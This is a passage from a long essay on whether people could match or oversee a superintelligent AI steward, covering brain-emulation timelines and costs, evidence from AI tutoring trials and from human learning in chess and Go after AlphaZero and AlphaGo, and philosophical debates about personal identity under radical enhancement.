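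If an uploaded person ran 365 times as fast as before, she would do a year's thinking in a day. She could read an AI's entire case for dismantling Mercury in a few hours. She would also need patience, because a two-second greeting from her husband would seem to last about twelve minutes.

No existing machine comes close to this. Schons describes a 2024 experiment at Fudan University in China, where 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs) simulated 86 billion very simple neurons at 1/120th of natural speed. That machine would take 120 years to simulate a year of Rosa's thought, so it would have to run about 44,000 times faster to finish in a day. The chips spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another. If an emulation had to update every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, running at Rosa's speed would leave about a quarter of a microsecond for each update, less time than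 today's networks usually need to pass a message between two computers. Chips designed for the job could do much better, but an uploaded mind wouldn't automatically be fast.

Copying could be more useful. A hundred Rosas could each check a different part of the case for dismantling Mercury and compare notes that evening. But they would have the same training and blind spots, so if one would overlook a flaw, the others probably would too. A hundred different engineers might catch more mistakes.

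A backup would protect her from accidents, though she would lose whatever had happened since she made it. It would also make editing herself less frightening, because she could go back to an earlier version if a change went wrong.

### Why a faster human would still be behind

At 365 times her old speed, Rosa could still hold only a few things in working memory at once. If a plan depended on how twenty quantities affected one another, she couldn't keep them all in mind, however quickly she went through them. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would ever produce a human insight. It probably wouldn't, and there may be insights that humans couldn't reach at any speed either.

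But Rosa, unlike a dog, can write. Mathematicians use writing to work through proofs that nobody could keep in their head at once. People went from stone tools to spacecraft with much the same brains, by working over a long time and keeping records. As a fast upload with many copies, Rosa might therefore be able to follow a superintelligence's reasoning on most large decisions and find some of its mistakes. That would be parity in understanding, or close to it. However, she would be less likely to come up with the plans herself, and the AI could also run fast and copy itself.

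To match a superintelligence's abilities, an uploaded person would need changes to how she thinks, perhaps a larger working memory or a way to learn a subject without years of practice. Someone would have to know which parts of the emulation to change. Making the copy might not teach them that, because it may be possible to copy a brain without understanding how it works.

Researchers could experiment by enlarging one region in a copy of Rosa and restoring the original if the copy became confused or cruel. But the copy would presumably be someone too. She might be terrified, and she might not agree that erasing her would only undo a mistake. Researchers who took this seriously would have to make small changes and wait to see their effects, which would use up some of the time that Rosa's speed had saved.

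Uploading also wouldn't remove the other obstacles to catching up. An emulation keeps the brain's organization, so the AI's latest improvements might not work in it. The AI might also keep improving.

Cost would also be a problem. Schons estimates that even a simple simulation of a human brain would need about 20,000 GPUs. At $2 an hour per GPU, Rosa would cost $40,000 an hour to run, and uploading eight billion people would take 160 trillion GPUs. A superintelligence could no doubt design something cheaper.

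### Whether emulation would come in time to matter

Schons expects convincing emulations of fly-sized brains in three to eight years. On optimistic assumptions, he puts the first mouse emulation in the 2030s and the first human one in the late 2040s, but he says the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute also says human emulation is likely a few decades away. The two estimates aren't independent, since one of the institute's investigators, Anton Arkhipov, co-wrote the 2025 report with Schons.

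Even these dates are for emulating a generic brain. Schons thinks the first human emulation will combine data from many people, so it won't have any particular person's memories or personality. It might be very useful to medicine, but it wouldn't make anyone now alive more intelligent. Rosa would have to wait for a further advance, which Schons considers even more speculative.

AI is improving so fast that superintelligence will probably arrive before uploading does, unless governments or companies hold it back for decades. That is a problem for people who hope that uploads of trusted humans could supervise the first superintelligence, or become it. Some of them reply that AI will speed up emulation research too, as it has already sped up the tracing of neurons. Schons doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole process, because much of the work is handling tissue, which can go only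 as fast as the chemistry allows.

A superintelligence would face some of the same delays. It might need to grow neurons in a dish for months to learn how they change with experience. It would also want to test the whole process on mice before trying it on a person, because a scan that missed something important would already have destroyed the brain. Still, it might do in a few years what would take humans decades.

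That would be too late for supervising the first superintelligence, but people who expect to spend centuries under a steward learning to share in decisions can wait ten years for the technology. The delay would matter most to people about to die. A steward could offer to preserve their brains in the meantime, though nobody yet knows whether current methods preserve everything an emulation would need.

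### Whether the research does more harm than good

Some people who would welcome uploads think nobody should work toward them now. They point out that researchers would understand parts of the brain long before they could emulate all of it. Suppose a project worked out how the cortex learns so much from so little experience, but not what makes people care about one another. An AI company could immediately use the discovery to build a more capable AI, but it would have no comparable discovery for making the AI kind. The project would then do harm long before it could produce an upload, and it might never produce one.

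One reply is that AI companies have borrowed very little from neuroscience in recent years and have advanced mainly through mathematics, engineering and larger computers. But this may be because neuroscience hasn't yet found much they could use, in which case the danger would grow as emulation got closer. A project could try to copy brains without understanding them, but in practice researchers have to understand neurons fairly well to fill the gaps in their data.

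Another reply is that a map of the brain's wiring gives an AI company less to work with than a model of learning would, because the map doesn't show how connections change when an animal learns. Maps might even make AI safer by showing how the brain produces sympathy or shame. This seems a good reason to treat mapping as less risky than research on learning, though the maps would also help the people who study learning.

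The argument matters more if AI developers still need to learn something from the brain. They are advancing so quickly without brain research that a few hundred emulation researchers probably make little difference to when superintelligence arrives. If AI progress stalled, or if governments agreed to stop it, a discovery about how brains learn could matter much more. The argument would matter least under a steward with no rival, because the steward could keep anyone from misusing the findings.

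## How far education and AI tutoring can take unenhanced people

A steward could start teaching people on its first day, without first working out how to scan a brain. One hopeful view is that teaching would achieve a lot, because most people learn only a small part of what they could. For example, a girl who leaves school at fourteen to earn wages might have been able to understand orbital mechanics. If everyone had an excellent tutor for life, an ordinary person might come to understand as much as a specialist does now, without any enhancement.

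In "The 2 Sigma Problem" (1984), the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with their own tutors scored two standard deviations higher than students in ordinary classes. No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading* explains that a gain of this size would lift an average student into the top 2 percent. Bloom called it a problem because no society could afford a tutor for every child, so he wanted cheaper methods that worked as well.

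Later researchers found much smaller benefits than Bloom did. He relied on short experiments in which the tutored students also got extra tests and feedback. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* points out that the effect "wasn't just tutoring" and that nobody has replicated it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a pooled estimate of 0.29 standard deviations for human tutoring programs, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. That is still very good for education. The median effect was 0.10 in a review of 747 randomized trials of educational programs, which the paper also cites.

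### What AI tutors have achieved

The most impressive result for an AI tutor comes from a Harvard trial that Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues ran with 194 physics students. Each student took one lesson with the AI and another in a class where students worked on problems together and got feedback. The team reported in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) that students learned more from the AI. Miller and Kestin later described gains "approaching a standard deviation". A full standard deviation would take an average student to the 84th percentile.

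The Harvard tutor was set up differently from an ordinary chatbot. According to KQED, it was instructed to have students try a problem before it revealed the answer, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for his own class. The trial also covered only two lessons, and doing well on one lesson is much easier than mastering a subject.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) is a World Bank study of a six-week after-school program in Nigeria. Secondary school students used Microsoft Copilot to practice English with guidance from teachers. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations, and their scores on a wider test that included digital skills improved by 0.31. BusinessDay reported the gains as equal to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, but that comparison partly reflects how little students in struggling schools learn in a year. The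 program also gave participants extra lessons, so the AI may not account for all of the improvement.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of about the same size from a much larger trial. It followed 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied mathematics and science. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as tutors that asked questions instead of giving answers and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. On exams without AI, students gained 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis, though the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice that. The trial was too small to show which tools worked best.

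AI has nearly solved Bloom's problem of cost, but the benefit is much smaller than he hoped. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor, or unrelated videos. They tested everyone on questions like those in the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. The AI and human tutors produced about the same improvement overall. People with an AI tutor got 1.5 to 2 more questions right out of 27 than people who watched the videos. One AI that matched the human tutors cost about 7 cents per session, compared with a typical $75 an hour for a human tutor.

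None of these tutors was a superintelligence. A much better tutor might identify exactly which idea a student had misunderstood and choose an example that would help. There is already some evidence that tutors can improve in this way. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students whose AI tutor chose the order of their practice problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam than students who got the problems in a fixed order.

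Northcutt and colleagues also suggest that people might go through "recursive human self-improvement", in which teaching tools improve people, the improved people use the tools better, and that better use keeps producing further gains. Their one-hour trial tested only whether the tools improve people.

How far teaching can take someone depends heavily on whether the gains continue. Suppose a year of excellent teaching makes a woman learn 10 percent faster. If every later year increased her speed by another 10 percent, she would be learning about 45 times as fast after forty years. If each year added only half as much as the year before, she would never learn more than about 21 percent faster than she did at the start. Minsky's observation that prodigies learn at most twice as quickly as other people suggests that the second case is closer to the truth, but nobody has tried giving a child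 an excellent tutor for eighteen years.

### Doing well with AI and knowing more without it

A student helped by a superintelligence could hand in brilliant work without understanding any of it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested for this problem with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some students practiced mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints written by teachers instead of solutions, and some without AI. They all then took an exam without AI.

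Two later experiments made similar comparisons. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proofs in which a random half of 153 students got AI help early. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let half use AI. A week later, everyone wrote another essay without it. The researchers also read the chat logs to see who had asked the AI for explanations and who had asked it to do the writing.

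| Students, compared with those who had no AI | Work they did with AI | Work they did later without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish students with the plain chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Turkish students with the guarded tutor | 127% better | About the same |
| Proof students with early AI access | 2.6 points higher on homework | No clear difference on the exam |
| Undergraduates who had AI write for them | Essay 1.5 standard deviations better | No clear difference |
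| Undergraduates who had AI explain things | No clear difference | Essay perhaps slightly better |

Students did much better on their homework with the plain chatbot, but an earlier version of the Turkish paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that they were using it as a "crutch". The guarded tutor avoided most of the harm to learning, but students didn't learn more with it than they would have without AI.

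The undergraduate results are more encouraging on average. Students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test that day and 0.21 higher a week later, though the later difference could be due to chance. The comparison between kinds of use is weaker evidence, because only about seven students had the AI do all the writing, and they chose to work that way, so they may already have differed from the others. But Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that steered learners toward using AI for explanations or hints, and in four of them the learners did better on later tests.

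Adults can have the same problem. Contractor and Reyes describe one study in which programmers used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of tools and then scored substantially worse than others when tested without it. In another, senior patent lawyers drafted better on their own after working with an AI assistant, but junior lawyers didn't. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why the AI's wording was better. If so, people may need a good ordinary education before they can learn much from watching a superintelligence work.

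People who rely on AI may also lose the habit of trying. In randomized experiments with 1,222 people, AI improved their work on tasks such as mathematics and reading while they had it, but afterward they did worse and gave up more often than people who had not used it (Liu 2026, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*). Relying on AI would therefore be poor preparation for finding a mistake in a steward's plan, which may require staying confused for weeks.

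Outside experiments, students don't have to use the guarded version. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of answers from a commercial mathematics platform in the years after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on the problems and learned less from them. The researchers compared problems that AI could easily answer with problems it couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. They didn't assign anyone to use AI.

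Companies have an incentive to encourage this kind of reliance. Liu calls current AI systems "short-sighted collaborators", because their developers optimize them to give instant and complete answers. A student with homework due at midnight wants the answer, and she may switch to another product if the first one keeps asking what she has tried. A company that charges by the month also benefits if its customers can't manage without it. Some companies ask their models to support users who say they want to learn, but a tired student may not say so.

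Customers may not notice the problem either. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who hadn't used AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the later test by about 25 percentage points. The actual effect was about 4 points. In the trial at 19 universities, exam scores rose but course ratings didn't, so a company that chose its tutor by student satisfaction could easily have discarded one that worked. A steward wouldn't need subscribers, but if its makers had trained it to please users, it might still give people answers when hints would have helped them more.

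### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

GRE tutors teach material that humans already understand. To follow a superintelligence, people would also have to learn things that no human had discovered. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn such things about chess from AlphaZero. This Google DeepMind program learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any human.

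AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The program then looks ahead at possible sequences of moves and picks the one it rates highest. The researchers compared the numbers along its preferred sequence with those along sequences it rated lower. They looked for a set of weights, *v*, that satisfied

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

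Here *z*⁺ is the list of numbers along the preferred sequence and *z*⁻ is the list along a worse one. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers, and it must be higher on the preferred sequence throughout. The researchers favored weights that used as few of the numbers as possible. Each set of weights was a candidate concept, meaning a feature of a position that AlphaZero played to bring about. They also searched for features it played to avoid.

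Most of the candidates were useless for teaching people anything new, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

1. They tried to teach each concept to an older, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions. They kept a concept only if the older version didn't already know it and then improved on new examples. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
2. They checked whether they could reconstruct the concept better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

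About 17 in every thousand candidates would pass both filters. Fifty passes through a small set of examples taught the older version of AlphaZero as much about those positions as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of its original training would have. This supports the hope that people could learn from an AI's discoveries much faster than the AI made them, although a brain doesn't learn the way AlphaZero does.

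The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose a natural move that developed a piece. AlphaZero instead provoked its opponent into advancing a pawn, which weakened the king's defenses, and could later give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, even though players normally value a queen at nine points and those two pieces at six together.

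All four grandmasters improved. One solved none of 12 puzzles before the lesson and 5 of 12 afterward, while another went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

The study is good evidence that people can learn something from a superhuman AI, but it doesn't show how much. It had no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. Because the researchers had thrown out most of the candidates, the results can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Even after the lesson, some of the best players in the world missed more than half the puzzles.

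Schut and colleagues also found it hard to put the concepts into words. They described one as using an opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but admitted that this might not capture its full depth. The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples. People learning about the plan for Mercury might have no such examples, because there is only one Mercury. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that AI can now explain its moves in English, but a clear explanation may still leave out concepts that have no name yet.

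### Human Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go offers a longer test with many more players. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and comparable programs soon became available to everyone. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's influence on elite players, reports that the quality of professionals' moves had been roughly stable, but then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years before leveling off. Younger players improved more. South Korean players who were doing military service and couldn't use the new programs didn't improve significantly, while players who had access did. This makes it likely that the AI caused the improvement.

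Some of the improvement probably came from imitation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that professionals have chosen the same moves as AI much more often since 2017. But the review also cites evidence that players began trying more new moves, and that these were associated with better decisions. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) compared over 118,000 games between humans, dating back to 1600, and found that AI had a modest and short-lived effect on how players opened. Copying the AI's first few moves is therefore unlikely to explain all of the gain.

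Players also seem to have learned to manage more complicated positions. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fights on a board depended on one another. When the measure is high, a single move can affect several fights at once. The measure began rising in professional games after 2008, when earlier programs were improving, then jumped between 2016 and 2019 and stayed high. AlphaGo can't explain all of the change, because the rise began before it appeared. Professionals still made more mistakes as the fights accumulated, while the strongest programs kept their error rates low.

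The best human Go players remain far behind the best programs. After losing to AlphaGo in 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, a newer program, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version of AlphaGo by 89 games to 11 a few months later. Beheim notes that no human has an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so a player 1,285 points behind should win about one game in 1,600.

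### What teaching leaves unchanged

Go professionals improved, but there is no sign that they think faster or can hold more in mind at once, and none of the tutoring trials measured a change in either. A good concept helps people work within these limits because it lets them treat several things as one, much as a driver sees a traffic jam without tracking forty cars. Better teaching could give people many more concepts like this. But if a decision depended on a hundred things that didn't fit any pattern a human could learn, a better teacher might not help.

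Time also limits how much a person can learn. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for sixty years would get through about 2.6 billion words. Meta trained Llama 3, an AI model from 2024, on about 15 trillion word fragments, or roughly 11 trillion words. Reading that much would take her more than 4,000 such lifetimes. Most of it wouldn't be worth reading, and a good tutor could save her years by choosing the best books. But a tutor can't extend her life, and her grandchildren won't inherit what she learned, so they will have to learn subjects like algebra from the beginning.

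A steward might use medicine to help people live for centuries without altering how they think. They could then study for much longer, though they would also forget a lot of what they learned. They could still learn only a tiny fraction of what the steward knew, so they would depend on it to choose what to teach them. A steward that wanted people to be able to disagree with it would have to teach them the best arguments against its own plans.

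## Whether a radically enhanced person would still be the same person

Becoming a superintelligence's equal would change a person far more than learning algebra does, perhaps so much that the result would be a different person. In that case, a steward that offered parity to Rosa, the civil engineer, would really be offering it to someone else who had her memories. Bostrom argues that becoming posthuman could be very good for people, but this argument would fail if they didn't survive the change. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* puts the worry as a question: if the person who enjoys the enhanced life "isn't 'really' me, what attraction could enhancement hold?" Offering parity would also be a doubtful test of whether the steward cares about Rosa, because the offer would benefit her replacement instead.

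"The same person" can mean someone with the same qualities or the same individual. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the difference with billiard balls. A white ball painted red is still the same ball, though it no longer looks the same, whereas two white balls that look the same are still two balls. Similarly, Parfit might be a changed man after his wedding, but he would still be the same individual. Enhancement would obviously change a person's qualities. The worry is that it might also replace that person with someone else.

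### Bodies, minds and what matters

On a bodily account of identity, Rosa survives as long as enough of her brain stays alive, even if its matter is replaced over time. A wooden ship can likewise lose every original plank in fifty years of repairs and still be the same ship, because it existed continuously throughout.

On a psychological account, whether Rosa is still the same person depends on her mental life. Parfit looked for direct links between a person at different times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having a belief or character trait. He called the connection from one day to the next "strong" if it includes at least half as many of these links as nearly everyone has over a day. Rosa at forty has few direct links to Rosa at five, so the account requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections between them. The chain must also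 have the right kind of cause. On a narrow version of the account, this must be the normal cause, which involves a living brain, but on a wider version it can be any reliable process.

On the narrow version, Parfit wrote, radical and unwanted changes of character would break the continuity if they came from tampering with the brain. Oddly, the same enhancement might therefore preserve Rosa if she chose it but not if a steward forced it on her.

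Parfit thought that identity mattered much less than people suppose. If a club stops meeting, and years later some members start one with the same name and rules, someone can know all of this and still ask whether it is the same club, but there is nothing left to find out. He thought the question of whether someone is still the same person could be empty in the same way. In his view, psychological connections are what matter, and they come in degrees.

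| Account | Slow enhancement over centuries | Sudden uploading |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Rosa survives while her brain lives, however much her character changes | She dies |
| Psychological | She survives if the chain never breaks | She survives on the wider version but not on the narrow one |
| Parfit's | She keeps less and less of what matters | An accurate upload keeps nearly all of what matters |

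Parfit's answers may surprise people who find uploading frightening and slow growth reassuring, because a person who grows slowly can lose psychological connections that uploading alone would preserve. But an upload would also have to change to match the AI, and would then start losing those connections.

Philosophers disagree about which changes a person would survive. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them about a machine that destroys a person's body and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter. 38 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and 31 percent that the person dies. A superintelligence couldn't settle this by uploading Rosa and asking her, because the upload would sincerely say it was Rosa whether or not she had survived.

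### Losing a tenth every decade

Suppose slow enhancement replaces a tenth of Rosa's remaining original memories and aims each decade, and that all of them are equally likely to go. After ten decades, the share she has left is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$$

At every stage she is 90 percent the same as she was ten years earlier, yet after a century she has less than 35 percent of what she started with, and after three centuries about 4 percent. She loses about 0.003 percent of herself a day, far too little to break Parfit's chain.

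The result depends heavily on which memories and aims she loses. Suppose half of them are deep ones, such as love for her children, and each decade she loses 2 percent of the remaining deep ones and 18 percent of the remaining others. She still loses a tenth of the total in the first decade, but she has about 48 percent left after one century and 27 percent after three.

In an earlier paper, *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit imagined beings with everlasting bodies whose memories and characters slowly fade. He suggested that one of them might say of a deed from long ago, "It was not I who did that, but an earlier self." The speaker could choose where one self ended and the next began. The philosopher David Lewis went further and, according to *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001), accepted that a body that outlasted its psychological connections would come to house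 a different person.

But Parfit's immortals lose themselves just by living a long time, without getting any smarter, and people would live as long as they liked even under a steward that only kept them comfortable. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, a critic of radical enhancement, sees the same danger. *Truly Human Enhancement*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes him as doubting that a normal human is built to sustain an identity for two hundred years or more. If he's right, Rosa could turn down every enhancement and still lose most of her present self. An enhancement such as a better memory might even help her keep it.

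### The copying problem

A steward that could scan Rosa's brain without harming it might use the scan to create a digital Rosa with the same childhood memories. The digital Rosa would go on to become the AI's equal, while the original Rosa would be no cleverer than before. If the steward did this for everybody, it could claim to have raised the whole human race, even though none of the people it scanned would have been improved.

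Chalmers argues against uploads that destroy the brain by first considering one that leaves it intact. After Dave is uploaded, Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the copy DigiDave. BioDave seems to be the one with a right to Dave's possessions and friends, so it's natural to say that he is Dave and DigiDave isn't. But destroying BioDave does nothing to DigiDave, so it's hard to see how it would turn DigiDave into Dave.

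One reply is that a person survives as whoever is most closely continuous with him, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. That makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to someone else. Chalmers thinks an optimist would do better to say that Dave divides and survives as both, as he might if surgeons put the two halves of his brain into separate bodies. Both would still have a claim to Dave's property.

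Parfit imagined that a faulty scanner sends his replica to Mars but damages his own heart, leaving him a few days to live. The replica promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book. Parfit argued that dying while his replica lived on would be about as good as ordinary survival, though he admitted that most people would find it almost as bad as death.

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks cases like this refute the view that a person is essentially a pattern. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), she quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who compared himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks, which persists even as the water changes. Schneider replies with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a man with an inoperable brain tumor pays to have his mind moved into an android. After the scan, he is still in the scanning tube and still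 dying. Kurzweil could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space. That would explain why the android isn't the same man, but it would also mean that nobody survives uploading.

### Replacing a brain one percent at a time

Chalmers is confident that gradual uploading is the safest kind. Suppose that each month a silicon circuit replaces 1 percent of Dave's brain and does exactly what the old tissue did. If Dave is the same person from each month to the next, then he is still Dave after a hundred months, when no tissue is left. Anyone who denies this has to say when he died or claim that he died gradually. If he died gradually, the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be slowly killing us too.

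Dave also has to stay conscious. Schneider warns that if microchips can't support consciousness, someone who replaced the wrong parts of her brain would become an unconscious imitation of herself. Chalmers argues that in that case Dave's consciousness would either vanish when one tiny part was swapped or fade while he went on insisting nothing had changed. He finds both hard to believe, but people who think only living tissue can be conscious would have to accept one of them.

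If a person can survive gradual uploading over a hundred months, it's hard to say why they couldn't survive it over a few hours, or a few seconds. Chalmers therefore leans toward thinking people could survive sudden uploading too, though he would hesitate to try it. A pessimist can answer that the person survives gradual uploading because of the stages in between. Repairing a ship plank by plank preserves it, even if the work takes only a day, but building a duplicate next to it doesn't.

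Chalmers thinks people could survive enhancement as well, if it changed one component at a time and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the last. But changing someone in small steps doesn't guarantee that they remain the same person. Parfit imagined surgeons replacing a few of his cells with cells like Greta Garbo's, then a few more, until nothing of him remained. Each operation makes very little difference, yet the woman who wakes up after the last one is clearly not Parfit. Dave has a stronger claim to being the same person because every new part does what the old part did. An enhanced part is supposed to do something different, so Rosa's case lies somewhere between Dave's and Parfit's.

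Schneider told TNW (2019) that drawing the line at 15 or 75 percent of the brain's neurons would seem arbitrary. She isn't against enhancement in general, and describes herself as a transhumanist, according to Horgan's interview *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* But she worries that people could end their lives by enhancing themselves and never find out.

### Agar and Jane Austen

Agar's main objection is that radical enhancement would cut people off from what they value, as he argued in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014). This objection doesn't depend on whether Rosa literally survives. People love Jane Austen's novels for what they reveal about human beings, and they love their spouses in distinctively human ways. A posthuman might find all of this trivial. Agar sees nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee, but given what he cares about,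 he thinks it would be a mistake for him to become either.

Agar's correspondent John Danaher explained for IEET how enhancement might affect a person's memories of their earlier life. The brain stores an outline of an event and fills it in later, using what the person knows and cares about at the time. Danaher had cycled 120 kilometers that morning and was proud of it, but a future self who could do this without effort might not think it worth remembering. Agar's own example was Anaplian, in Banks's novel *Matter*, who cares less and less about her old self as she acquires new powers. Danaher noted that she came from a backward and patriarchal society, so she may have had other reasons to care less about her old self.

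Danaher asked why people couldn't change gradually, keeping strong links between stages. Agar answered that dementia is still bad when it comes on gradually. He's right that going slowly doesn't make a bad change good. But dementia takes abilities away, and it isn't obvious that greater intelligence would make someone stop loving Austen. Plenty of people understand her novels far better at fifty than at fifteen, and love them more.

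Transhumanists can also reply that some of these losses are welcome. A man who has always wanted to be less jealous won't mourn his jealousy, and Parfit thought that "only the very self-satisfied" would regard such changes as death. If enhancement moves Rosa toward the person she already hopes to be, the arithmetic above overstates her loss by counting the aims she gives up. Other transhumanists accept Agar's limits for adults and suggest that each generation could go a little further than its parents. Rosa wouldn't become the AI's equal this way, but people in some later generation might.

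### Choosing a life one can't imagine

Even if Rosa were sure to survive, she would have trouble knowing what she was agreeing to. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire, immortal and amazingly strong. All your friends have already done it and say it's the best thing ever, but they may be judging by what they like now that they are vampires.

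In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) made the same point about having a first child. The standard way to choose rationally is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. Someone who has never had a child can't assign a value to what it would be like for her, because she can find out only by having one. Having a child may also change what she values. Paul compared her to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Even if Mary somehow knew that seeing red would bring her joy, she wouldn't know what that joy would be like.

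This limits how informed Rosa's consent could be. A steward could explain the procedure and its risks, and truthfully predict that she would be delighted afterward. But a drug that destroyed everything she now cares about could also delight her, so she couldn't judge from the prediction whether the new life was worth having. Refusing would be no better informed, since Paul thinks staying childless because of what one imagines parenthood would be like is as irrational as having a child for that kind of reason.

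Paul's argument is about choices that depend on what it would be like to live a certain life. Rosa may have other reasons for wanting enhancement. If she wants a say in what happens to Mercury, she can judge whether enhancement would help her get it without knowing how being enhanced would feel.

Rosa could also be enhanced in small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* observes that love transforms people gradually, though smiling at a new acquaintance or going for coffee doesn't transform anyone by itself. A slightly better memory would give Rosa some idea of what a much better one was like. But by the time she consented to the tenth step, nine enhancements would already have changed her, and she might want things that would have appalled her at the start.

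Danaher compares this problem to taking up smoking. A man who cares about his health can't trust his future self, who will be addicted, so he has to restrict that self's choices now. Rosa might similarly tell the steward to stop if she ever lost interest in her husband. If she then lost interest but asked to continue, the steward would have to decide which Rosa to obey. Her earlier instruction would at least be a clear warning that the woman who accepted the steward's offer might not have wanted the result.

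### Growing up

An eight-year-old who plans to be an astronaut and live next door to her best friend will probably do neither. By forty, she will have forgotten most of what happened to her when she was eight, and she may care a great deal about things that didn't interest her then, such as mortgages. She couldn't have imagined this life as a child, and nobody asked for her consent to it. Yet people don't think the child has died. So losing most of one's aims and memories isn't enough to make a change a death, or even a misfortune.

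Agar accepts that growing up is good for children but points out that most of them want to. He also thinks adults have authority over the plans they made as children because adults reason better. Parents shouldn't let an eight-year-old marry, since her adult self would probably object. If Rosa expected to become a posthuman, she would likewise have to treat her own marriage as something a wiser self might dismiss. And if she kept growing for centuries, she would always have a still wiser self ahead of her. Danaher discusses this part of Agar's book in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014).

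This seems too strong. People marry at twenty-five knowing they will be different at sixty, and they don't treat the marriage as provisional. But the comparison with growing up fails in other ways. The eight-year-old's best friend is growing up too and will probably forget her just as quickly, whereas Rosa's husband might stay as he is and lose the woman he married. A child who never grew up would miss most of what life offers, but Rosa already has a good adult life she could keep. The child's parents were once children, so they know roughly what she will gain and lose. The steward was never human, and the first people to approach its abilities would have no predecessors who had gone through the same change.

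A steward could make up for some of this. It could offer Rosa's husband the same changes at the same pace. It could also let a few volunteers go slightly ahead of everyone else, then ask them what they missed while they could still explain it to the others.

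## Whether people could help steer civilization without matching AI's intelligence

Rosa might hear what the volunteers missed and decide to stay as she is, but still want a say in what happens to Mercury. People already direct experts they can't match. A town council that can't check its engineer's calculations for flood defenses can still tell her to protect the school before the golf course, ask another engineer for a second opinion, and replace her if the school floods. People who think parity is unnecessary hope to deal with a superintelligence in much the same way.

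### Why knowing better doesn't make anyone boss

Plato wanted philosophers to rule because they would know what was good. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this kind of rule guardianship and argued against it in *Democracy and its critics* (1989). In an essay drawn from his work on nuclear weapons, Dahl wrote that guardians would have to know what is good and how to achieve it, and have the virtue to pursue it. An expert on missiles may know how to deter an attack without knowing how many deaths a country should risk in doing so.

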